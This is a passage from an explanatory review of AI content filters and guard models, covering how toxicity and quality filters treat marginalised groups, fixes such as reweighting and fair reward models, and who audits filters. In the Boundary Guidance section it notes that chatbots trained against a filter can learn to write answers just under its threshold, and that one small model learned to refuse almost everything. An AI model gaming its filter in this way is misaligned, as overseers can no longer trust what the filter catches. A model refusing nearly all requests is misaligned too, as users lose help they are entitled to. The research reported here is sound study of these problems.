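At these rates, choosing Qwen3Guard over Llama Guard 4 would block about 70 more harmless texts for each additional harmful text blocked. That could be reasonable if the harmful text encouraged a suicide and excessive if it contained a swear word. The benchmark counts both as harmful, but it has only 173 texts on suicide and self-harm and far more on profanity and harassment combined.

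The false positive rates would probably be much lower on ordinary messages, such as requests for recipes or help with homework. All the benchmark's safe texts come from one dataset, and the researchers called a text safe if its highest Perspective score was 0.5 or less. About 79% of the safe texts scored above 0.3, so most were borderline cases.

Perspective's scores determined the labels of 85% of the benchmark's texts, which creates a more serious problem for underrepresented groups. If Perspective gives a harmless post a high score because of an identity word or a reclaimed slur, the benchmark labels the post harmful and penalizes a guard model that correctly allows it. The benchmark doesn't break down its results by group, so readers can't tell whether the model that catches the most texts labeled harmful also blocks the most harmless speech about LGBTQ+ people.

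Audits that focus on wrongly blocked speech provide less evidence about the abuse that filters miss. Proebsting and colleagues measured only false alarms, so a filter that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Chance and Chang included derogatory posts, but every post contained one of three slurs, so their test provides little evidence about abuse that uses other words. Sabadin and colleagues measured both false alarms and missed abuse, but on short synthetic sentences.

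The dispute is partly about whom each kind of mistake harms. The people whose harmless speech a filter blocks may also be frequent targets of abuse, so loosening the filter for everyone could leave them with less protection. ShieldGemma's amended policy had this effect because it lowered the scores of derogatory slurs as well as reclaimed ones. Comparing filters fairly would require a representative sample of real messages, labelled by people from the groups concerned, with both error rates reported for each group. None of these studies had such a sample.

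## What happens to the finished model, and can the filters be made fairer?

Training a language model on data filtered for toxicity makes it less toxic, but can also make it worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups. Quality filters remove far more text, but their effects have been studied much less. Developers can undo some of the damage by giving more weight to the data that remain, and they can train reward models to treat groups more alike. Many of these fixes require developers to know who belongs to which group.

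### Does removing a group's text make the model worse for that group?

The most direct test for text is an early study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). The researchers removed documents from C4 that the toxicity classifier Perspective scored above a threshold, then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They then sampled 25 continuations of each toxic prompt from each model. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 87% for the model trained on all of C4 to 63%, 56% and 41% for the models trained on filtered data. Perspective scored the continuations as well as the training data, but human raters agreed that the methods in the study reduced toxicity.

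Filtering also made the model worse at predicting other text, disproportionately so for text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. C4's blocklist had already removed some of that text before the experiment began, so the comparison may understate the full effect of filtering.

Filtering the outputs reduced toxicity more than the strictest training filter did. This method generated up to four continuations and kept the first that scored below 0.01 on a separate toxicity classifier, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. It cut the chance of a toxic continuation from 87% to 31% without removing any training data. It isn't necessarily fairer, because the classifier may give high scores to harmless text about some groups.

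*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making an existing model, GPT-2, less toxic. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. One method, steering the model with a toxicity classifier as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White Mainstream English (WME) and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

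Another method let the researchers vary the strength of the treatment. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in AAL as on matching WME tweets. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. The gap also grew at lower strengths, which matters because few developers would use a setting that damages a model so badly. Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 tweets, half in each variety, found that the treated models lost more quality when the prompt was in AAL.

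Xu and colleagues attribute these results to biased toxicity labels, which cause the methods to suppress AAL and identity words along with abuse. Only one of the four methods, further training GPT-2 on comments labelled harmless, resembles data filtering. The study therefore supports the claim that a toxicity classifier can pass its bias on to a language model more strongly than the claim that missing training data harms a group.

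*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared toxicity and quality filters by training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Removing every C4 document that Perspective scored above 0.3 cut the data by 39% and lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%. Having less data may explain part of that loss, but a quality filter that removed 54% of the data raised performance by 0.7%, and one that removed 9% raised it by 2.5%. Quality filtering also made the models more likely to write toxic text.

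The toxicity filters made the models less likely to write toxic text but worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning for that task. This could hurt the targets of abuse, since developers build guard models from language models. The study didn't compare results across groups.

### Newer training experiments

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, questioned whether removing toxic text is the best way to make a model harmless. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussion. Each model continued prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset whose toxic examples target 13 groups. The table gives the toxicity of these continuations on a scale from 0 to 100.

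| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but easier to detoxify. The best results came at about 10% 4chan text, and adding more made steering less effective. The researchers think a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so a developer can suppress it without disturbing much else. In a toy experiment with artificial sequences, a tiny model's representations of rare sequences overlapped heavily with those of other sequences, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added more examples of the rare ones. A dialect that a filter has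 made rare might have the same problem, but the study didn't test dialects.

The result also doesn't show that the 4chan model serves any group better. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, which has known errors on identity words, and the models trained with 4chan text also had more training text in total.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested the usual argument for quality filters, that models learn more from good text, and found that it depends on how much computing power a developer has. The researchers compared a sample of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which used the full DataComp-LM process and kept 2% of the tokens. The smallest models did better when trained on most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text after enough passes through it.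 The models were judged by how well they predicted cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic text, so unfiltered training data gave these larger models better results even on the kinds of writing that filters favour.

Developers won't be able to drop their filters soon based on this finding. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a pool of 240 trillion tokens might work better without filtering at about 10^30 computing operations. By their formula, that is enough to train a model with about 700 trillion parameters on the whole pool once. They also measured overall performance, so their results don't show which groups would benefit.

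Adding examples can sometimes do more than removing them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a filter that removed discussion of AI from the training data. Once the researchers added synthetic examples of good behaviour, the filter helped only marginally more, both before and after post-training. The filter didn't target text about people, so researchers would need to test separately whether the same holds for text about underrepresented groups.

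The evidence that filtering affects some regions more than others is stronger for images. *No Filter* (2024) compared a model trained on English image-text pairs with one trained on pairs from around the world. Both used a billion pairs that had passed a quality filter.

| Test | English data | Global data |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects from many countries (Dollar Street) | 46.1% | 48.3% |
| Landmarks around the world | 28.2% | 30.7% |
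| Standard object recognition (ImageNet) | 67.0% | 66.3% |
| Finding the caption for a picture (COCO) | 56.7% | 52.8% |

As with the CLIP filter, the loss did not show up on the standard tests. The differences are small, and the tests measure how well a system recognizes places and objects, which is only part of how well it serves the people who live there.

Stranisci and Hardmeier, and Deas and colleagues, measured what text filters remove but didn't train models on the filtered text. To test how filtering affects a model's handling of AAL, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether a quality filter screened their data. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a suitable measure. It splits matching AAL and standard English texts into a beginning and a continuation, then checks whether a model treats an AAL continuation as more natural after an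 AAL beginning. Showing harm to users would take a further experiment in which AAL speakers use both models after post-training, which could shrink or widen the difference between the models.

### Giving more weight to what remains

The best-documented fix comes from an image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes classifiers that removed violent and sexual images from the training data. This filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, a woman-to-man pass-rate ratio of about 0.91. For the prompt "a ceo", a test model trained on unfiltered data drew mostly men, and one trained on filtered data drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

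To correct this, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each remaining image then got this weight in training:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so it counts as much as four images with a weight of 1. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple, because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories that the filter had thinned out. After reweighting, one of the two words appeared 1% less often than before filtering, and the other 1% more often.

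This method needs no list of groups and no labels, and it lets a developer keep sexual images out while restoring women's share with other pictures. But it only returns the data to their original balance, so a generator that drew mostly male chief executives before filtering would still do so. It also can't restore lost variety. If a filter removes 990 of 1,000 pictures of breastfeeding, the developer can count each remaining picture 100 times, but the generator will still learn from only ten.

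OpenAI had set its filters to catch nearly everything harmful, and they removed about 5% of the dataset, though most of the removed images broke no rule. For the next version, it loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that this enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no figures. An early version tended to depict people who were white, young and female, so OpenAI also had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to specify more varied people. These rewrites sometimes changed details of the user's request or added people to scenes that hadn't included any.

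Developers can also raise the weight of chosen categories directly. Wang and colleagues raised seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Māori, to 1% each of their image-text data, from between 0.001% and 0.267%. Results improved on tests of rare languages and cultural diversity, with little effect on common languages. Reaching 1% means using each example about four times as often for the most common of the seven languages, but about 1,000 times as often for the rarest, so the rarest languages still need new data.

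### Better examples and better labels

A developer could instead change what the filter learns. For a quality filter, this might mean adding rural journalism or essays in AAL to the "good" examples. The developer would still need to test the filter, because in tests by Deas and colleagues, a filter's reference text wasn't enough to predict how it scored AAL.

In *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) combined existing datasets on hate speech, bias, emotion and other subjects into one with 106 categories, and fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on it to act as a safety filter. The filter had a macro F1 score of 0.83 on prompts, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.61 for Llama Guard. Macro F1 is higher when a classifier catches more of the right items and raises fewer false flags, and it counts each category equally.

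Machlovi and colleagues conclude that diverse data make moderation fairer. Their main comparison is weak evidence for this, because their model had trained on data from the benchmark used for the comparison and the other models hadn't. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on labels from a varied panel of annotators and the other on the same number of labels from a uniform panel, and compare their error rates for each group.

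They also treat disagreement between annotators as information and measure it with entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when opinion is evenly split. With natural logarithms, a 3–2 split between "safe" and "unsafe" gives 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two labels. A developer who keeps only the majority label would treat that text as safe. Recording the split preserves the minority's view, but someone still has to decide whether the filter should block the text.

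### Separate thresholds and human review

If a filter scores one group's material too low, a developer can lower that group's threshold. In the earlier example, the two groups had average scores of 0 and −0.3, and a threshold of 1 passed 16% of the first group's items and 9.7% of the second's. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.7 would raise its pass rate to 16%.

To lower the filter's threshold for one group's text, the developer must know which items belong to that group, and mistakes can stop the change from helping it. Most of the C4 pages that the dialect classifier labelled as African American Language (AAL) with the highest confidence had no identifiable AAL features, so a lower threshold for those pages would mostly admit other text.

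Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add that separate thresholds change decisions without correcting the scores behind them. If a reward model ranks a group's best answers below that group's worst ones, no threshold will fix the order. Best-of-n selection doesn't use a threshold, so a developer would have to adjust the scores. A developer can also change a guard model's decisions without retraining by explaining an exception in its prompt, but the tests on reclaimed slurs showed that this can let more abuse through.

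Human review can correct individual mistakes. While developing its DALL·E 2 filters, OpenAI deliberately set a classifier to flag too much, had people label the flagged images, and retrained the classifier on those labels. OpenAI also searched for images similar to harmful ones the classifier had missed. The reviewers improved the filter without having to see every image it would later classify.

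Reviewing a live system's decisions takes more work. If a chatbot receives ten million messages a day and 1% score close to the threshold, reviewers who spend a minute on each would need about 1,700 hours a day. If they see only scores between 0.4 and 0.6, they would also miss the filter's confident mistakes, such as a harmless post that scored 0.95. Checking a random sample from each part of the scale would find such errors, but it wouldn't help most of the people affected in time.

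### Why equal pass rates and equal error rates conflict

Researchers call equal pass rates across groups "demographic parity" and equal error rates across groups "equalised odds". No useful filter can achieve both when the true rate of harm differs between groups.

Suppose groups A and B each send 1,000 messages, and 200 of group A's messages and 100 of group B's are harmful. In both groups, a safety filter catches 80% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

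| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 40 of 800 | 45 of 900 |
| Total flagged | 200 | 125 |
| Pass rate | 80% | 87.5% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 64% |

The filter has the same error rates for both groups, but it passes 80% of group A's messages and 87.5% of group B's. To lower group B's pass rate to 80%, the filter would have to flag 75 more of its messages. Even if those included all 20 of the harmful messages it had missed, the other 55 would be harmless, and group B's false positive rate would rise from 5% to 11%. To raise group A's pass rate to 87.5%, the filter would have to release 75 of the group's flagged messages. At most 40 of those could be harmless, so at least 35 would be harmful, and group A's false negative rate would rise from 20% to at least 37.5%.

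In general, if two groups have the same error rates, the difference between the shares of their messages that a filter flags is:

(harm rate of A − harm rate of B) × (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

Here the difference is 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5 percentage points. It disappears only if the harm rates are equal or the two error rates add up to 1. If the error rates add up to 1, the filter is useless because it flags harmless messages at the same rate as harmful ones.

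The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the measured rate of harm depends on who labels the messages. If annotators call harmless AAL offensive, AAL speakers will seem to send more harmful messages than they do, and equalising error rates against those labels would preserve the bias. Equal pass rates don't depend on the labels, so they offer some protection when a developer distrusts the labels. When the labels are accurate and the harm rates differ, forcing equal pass rates means blocking more harmless messages from one group or releasing more harmful ones from the other.

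### Training a reward model to treat groups alike

Choi and colleagues' method, FARO, builds fairness into the reward model during training. Let p be the probability that the usual preference formula gives to the answer a person actually preferred. Ordinary training tries to make p high overall. FARO also limits how much the average p can differ between groups, using one of three constraints:

- **Demographic parity:** The average p must be nearly the same for every group.
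- **Equalised odds:** The averages must match separately among the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and among those it ranks wrongly.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** The averages must match among people who share another attribute that the model may legitimately use, such as age.

These names have somewhat different meanings elsewhere. Demographic parity usually ignores whether decisions are right, but here p measures agreement with people's choices, so the constraint is close to equal accuracy. Equalised odds usually separates cases by their true outcome, but FARO separates them by whether the model's ranking was right. The third constraint compares groups of real examples, so it isn't a counterfactual test.

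Training minimises this total:

preference error + λ × (amount by which the gap exceeds the permitted limit)

Suppose the average p is 0.70 for one group and 0.62 for another, and the permitted gap is 0.02. The gap of 0.08 is 0.06 too large, so the training program raises λ, which increases the penalty on the excess, and then adjusts the reward model again. It repeats these two steps until the gap is small enough or training ends. To save computation, it compares every group with one reference group. Ten groups then need nine comparisons instead of 45, but two groups that are each within 0.02 of the reference may differ by up to 0.04.

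A reward model can satisfy such a constraint by getting worse for the group it used to serve best. Keeping the preference error in the total discourages this but doesn't rule it out. Choi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the remaining unfairness. One part of that limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving that part takes four times as many examples from that group. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the groups with the least data.

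The researchers trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models. They first tested the reward models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some of the questions don't give enough information to answer, so a model that names a person may be relying on a stereotype. The table shows bias scores on those questions, where 0 means no bias.

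| Starting model | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy on the same questions changed by −1.3 to +4.4 percentage points. Demographic parity cut bias by more than half with Gemma, while equalised odds made little difference with any model.

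The second test was best-of-n selection. Each language model wrote ten responses to each prompt that mentioned people's identities, and the reward model picked one. The researchers divided the average toxicity of the selected responses by that of responses taken directly from the language model. For Gemma, the ratio fell from 0.71 in the baseline to 0.19 with the equalised-odds constraint. For Phi it fell only from 1.01 to 0.93 at best, and for Qwen from 0.95 to 0.91. A classifier scored the toxicity, so a reward model could also have lowered its ratio by favouring responses that avoided identity words.

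Both tests compare FARO with the original language model, not with an ordinary reward model trained on PRISM without the constraints, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM's varied users. The tests measure stereotypes and toxicity, which could both improve even if the reward model still matches some groups' preferences less often. Choi and colleagues argue mathematically that a fairer reward model should produce a chatbot at least as fair as an ordinary one would, apart from a small error. A direct check would train larger chatbots with FARO's reward model and with an ordinary one, then have people from each group rate the answers.

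### Moving outputs away from the threshold

Another repair changes the generator to suit its filter. Developers often train a chatbot to avoid being blocked, which can teach it to write answers that score just under the threshold, where a filter makes most of its mistakes. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose a method called Boundary Guidance, which rewards answers that the filter can classify confidently:

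reward = usefulness score + |t − 0.5|

Here t is the guard model's estimate of the chance that an answer is unsafe, and 0.5 is the threshold. An answer with a t of 0.45 gets a bonus of 0.05, and one with a t of 0.02 gets 0.48. An answer with a t of 0.98 also gets 0.48, because the filter will reliably block it.

Ball and Haupt tested four language models with up to 14 billion parameters, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The average harmfulness score fell for all four, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Helpfulness rose significantly for two models and didn't change significantly for the other two.

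The method was less reliable without the usefulness score. The smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. With a weaker guard model, ShieldGemma, a larger model's overall helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

Boundary Guidance could also make a group's speech rarer. Suppose a chatbot can give the same harmless answer in AAL or in WME, and the guard model gives the AAL version a t of 0.35 and the WME version 0.05. The filter would pass both, but the AAL answer gets a bonus of 0.15 and the WME answer gets 0.45. If the two are equally useful, training will make the AAL answer less common. The same would happen to harmless answers that mention being gay or Muslim if those words raise t.

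An audit of blocked answers would miss this change. The false positive rate might even fall, because the chatbot would no longer write the answers that the filter used to block by mistake. The method could instead help a group if the chatbot learned to write AAL answers that the guard model confidently scored as safe. Ball and Haupt report results by type of prompt, such as harmless requests and attempts to get round the safety rules, so their experiments can't show which happens. They warn that the method may fail where a filter gives wrong scores with high confidence. Counting dialect features and identity words in a chatbot's answers before and after training would show which happened to that model.

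### Group labels and privacy

Separate thresholds, FARO and any check that error rates are equal all require group labels. A developer can ask people to describe themselves, as PRISM did, or use software to infer their groups from what they write. Inference saves users from filling in a form, but it is less accurate and most likely to fail for people whose writing doesn't fit the patterns the software relies on. It also leaves the company with a record of users' probable race, religion or sexuality, which most of them never agreed to share. A leak could endanger users in countries where homosexuality is a crime.

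The risk depends on when the labels are needed. A separate threshold requires a label for every item the filter judges. FARO needs labels only during training, to calculate the gaps, and the finished reward model can score answers without knowing the user's group. A developer could therefore collect labels from paid volunteers rather than ordinary users. Legal limits on collecting such data also favour this approach.

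Combining attributes can leave very few people in each group. Two genders, six racial groups and four categories of marital status make 48 groups. If 1,500 volunteers were spread evenly, each group would have about 31 people, but in practice some would have only one or two. A developer couldn't measure error rates reliably for groups that small, and publishing their results could reveal who the members are.

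## Who audits these filters today, and what can outsiders see?

Academics have done most of the published audits, usually on filters they could download or query online. Hong and colleagues could study DataComp's image filter because its builders released the unfiltered pool. Proebsting and colleagues could study five moderation services because the companies accept text from outsiders. Developers know much more about their own filters but publish little of what they know. Outsiders can test many scoring models but can rarely find out what a company's filter has removed.

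A few developers have published audits of their own filters, choosing for themselves what to measure. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the toxicity classifier Perspective, published Dixon and colleagues' 2018 findings about the classifier's mistakes on identity words, and later ran a public competition to reduce them, using about two million online comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls this openness rare among commercial providers. OpenAI measured how its DALL·E 2 filters affected captions that mentioned women, and Meta published Llama Guard 4's error rates in several languages.

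### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports, most of them for models on six leaderboards. They searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "stereotype", and checked whether the developers had released their filtering scripts and data. The developers of early models such as BERT paid little attention to harmful training text. Later developers described their filters and released the results. C4, for example, is available both filtered and unfiltered. The most recent reports tend to be vague. In its report on Gemma, Google mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content", without specifying the classifiers, their thresholds, or how much text they removed.

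The newest models in the survey date from around the end of 2024, and some developers have disclosed more since then. Ettinger and colleagues released the pool of documents from which they chose Olmo 3's training data. Reflection AI reported how much text each of Beam's filters removed, but not whose text it was.

Disclosure seems to be falling across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

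Part of the drop comes from changes to the index. The researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, all with below-average scores. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. But *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which hosts the index, shows that companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, and stricter scoring can't directly explain that decline.

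Three of the indicators cover how a company processes its training data, for what purpose and by what techniques. Another covers whether any third party has direct access to the data used to build the model, which means the data left after filtering. None covers what the filters removed or how results differed between groups, so a company could get full marks without publishing a pass rate for any group.

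Releasing a model's weights doesn't make its training data public. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba offered downloadable models, but their average score was only 30. Open-source developers are ahead in describing their training data, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

### What a blocked user can find out

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, read the moderation policies of 14 US-based tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. They collected the policies in late 2024, so some may have changed. Seven tools' policies mentioned automated filters and five mentioned human reviewers, but many gave few details. One passage in the policy for Adobe's image generator Firefly referred only to "available technologies, vendors, or processes".

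Only five of the 14 clearly explained how a user could appeal without legal action, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions rather than blocked prompts or answers. The image tool DreamStudio told users unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt. If a filter blocks a harmless question about being gay, the user may therefore have no way to report the mistake, and the developer loses a source of evidence about the filter's false positives.

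Some users complain in public. Gao and colleagues collected 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation during creative tasks, with 33,465 comments, and found frequent frustration with unjustified blocks and poor support. Complaints like these can show that a type of mistake happens, but outsiders can't calculate a false positive rate from them because they don't know how many harmless requests went through. Most of the complaints also can't be sorted by the user's group.

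Company totals have a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images related to the 2024 US election campaign, but that figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were mistakes.

### Five levels of access

What an audit can establish depends on what the auditor can examine.

| What outsiders can examine | A question they can answer | A question they can't answer |
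|---|---|---|
| Finished outputs | Does the chatbot refuse harmless requests about Islam more often than similar ones about Christianity? | Did a guard model or the chatbot's own training cause the refusals? |
| Scores | Does changing "straight" to "gay" raise a text's toxicity score? | At what score does a particular product block a text? |
| The scoring model itself | Does the gap shrink if we retrain the model on other examples? | What did the model remove from a company's private data? |
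| The discarded data | What share of the pages in African American Language (AAL) did the filter remove? | Did the annotators' attitudes cause the low scores? |
| Annotation records | Did annotators from different groups label the same texts differently? | How much did those differences change what the filter removed? |

The Guardian's tests of whether chatbots would remove a woman's hijab examined only finished outputs, so they couldn't show which rule or model allowed the edits. Most audits of commercial moderation services use scores or verdicts. Abdel Magid and colleagues needed the scoring models themselves, because noise optimisation uses gradients, which an online scoring service doesn't normally return. A downloaded model also stays the same, so another researcher can repeat the test years later.

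Researchers can sometimes recover the data a filter discarded by downloading the filter and running it on a public web crawl. If the filter is private, they need the developer's help. Annotation records are the hardest to find. Taylor and colleagues had to piece together the history of LAION's aesthetic predictor from scattered sources.

### The Perspective API

Perspective shows what can go wrong when a whole field relies on a model it can't inspect. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free API, which lets other programs submit a comment and get back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The service covers 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

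Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing it with other detectors of abuse | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring abuse in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticising the tool itself | 18 |

One researcher sorted the papers into categories by hand. A language model was used as a check, and its labels matched the researcher's 80% of the time, so the breakdown by category is less certain than the total.

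The scores are hard to interpret. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* "likely to make people leave a discussion", but its instructions let annotators apply the label if *either* condition was met. Jigsaw also scaled the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of similar comments on a real forum are toxic. The service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. If a developer submitted a long web page in one piece, only the opening lines would affect the score.

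Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. A researcher comparing an old model's published score with a new model's fresh score could therefore have mistaken Jigsaw's update for an improvement in safety.

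Perspective's errors could also reinforce one another, because researchers and developers used it to label examples for other classifiers, filter training data and grade finished models. A language model that avoids a subject Perspective wrongly penalises would get a better grade, which would hide the harm. The image scoring models that both filter and evaluate have the same problem.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how strong this effect is. Some studies had an independent check, such as the human raters in Welbl and colleagues' experiment. Harsh and colleagues' guard-model benchmark is more exposed to the effect because most of its labels came from Perspective.

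Because Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were, outsiders can measure Perspective's biases but can't explain them. In one test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. The cause might be too few Hindi examples, annotators who didn't know the word, or something else.

The service closes on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits in February 2026, and it isn't directly helping users move to another tool. Once the service closes, outsiders won't be able to repeat old measurements or test the model on new sentences.

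To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and published scores for 5.9 million texts. These include about 89,000 synthetic sentences that Dixon and colleagues built to test how classifiers score identity words. The archive will let researchers compare future classifiers with Perspective on the same texts, but it can't show how earlier versions of Perspective scored them. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines. As a precedent, they point to Meta, which in 2022 handed its testing platform Dynabench to the non-profit MLCommons.

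The obvious replacements have some of the same problems. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Researchers can download open guard models and keep a fixed copy, but whoever writes the policy prompt decides what counts as harm. Hartmann and colleagues want a successor with numbered versions, published annotation records and funding from several institutions. They also argue that no tool should be used both to label training data and to evaluate the models trained on it.

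They also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

### How large an audit has to be

Even an auditor with full access can miss a serious gap by testing too few items. Suppose a guard model wrongly flags 10% of one group's harmless messages and 5% of another's. The number of harmless messages needed from each group is approximately:

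n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there were no real gap, the audit would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the audit would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. For rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 messages per group.

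| Rates to tell apart | Items needed per group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | about 95 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 8% and 5% | about 1,050 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |

With 100 items per group and rates near 50%, an audit can reliably find only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. It would miss a 10-point gap about 70% of the time. Chance and Chang had 100 posts for each slur, and only some of those were harmless, so a similar study could easily miss a moderate difference in false positive rates.

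Comparing more groups requires more items per group. Nine groups form 36 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average even if the filter treated all the groups alike. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% raises the requirement from 430 items per group to about 900. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If an auditor makes 430 sentences by putting different words into 43 templates, the filter may react the same way to every sentence from a template, in which case the test will be less informative than its size suggests.

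A sound audit of two groups would start with real messages from both, similar in topic and length. Several members of each group would judge which messages were harmless. With three judgments per message, 860 messages would require 2,580 judgments. The auditor would also need a separate set of harmful messages to compare false negative rates. The auditor would then run all the messages through the filter within a few days, record the dates and the threshold, and resubmit some messages at the end. A change in their scores could mean that the developer had updated the model during the test.

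### Who could do the auditing

No type of auditor is strong in independence, access and skill all at once. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Auditor | Independence from the developer | Access | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Potentially all five levels | Knows the system, but may not know a group's language |
| Paid firm | Limited if the developer chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract allows | Experienced in testing; knowledge of particular groups varies |
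| Academics | Usually high, though some have company funding or jobs | Mostly open models and public services | Strong in statistics; knowledge of particular groups varies |
| Affected communities | High, unless the developer pays them | Mostly finished outputs | Know the language and the harms, but may need technical help |
| Regulators | High | Potentially all five levels, if the law lets them demand records | Varies; may need outside experts |

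Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outside evaluators test their models before release. The transparency index is an example of how close academics and companies can be. One of its lead researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, but the team had already finalised the scores, and it disclosed the move and had another member review his work.

GLAAD, a US advocacy organisation for LGBTQ people, drew on published research and its own monitoring to write *Build for Everyone* (2026), a set of recommendations for AI developers. It asks companies to give independent researchers, including LGBTQ organisations, the data they need to audit models, and to pay outside experts fairly for their time. It also recommends more accurate training data, human review of moderation decisions and less collection of data about users' identities. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ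 bias* (2026) points out that the problems GLAAD describes also affect other minorities.

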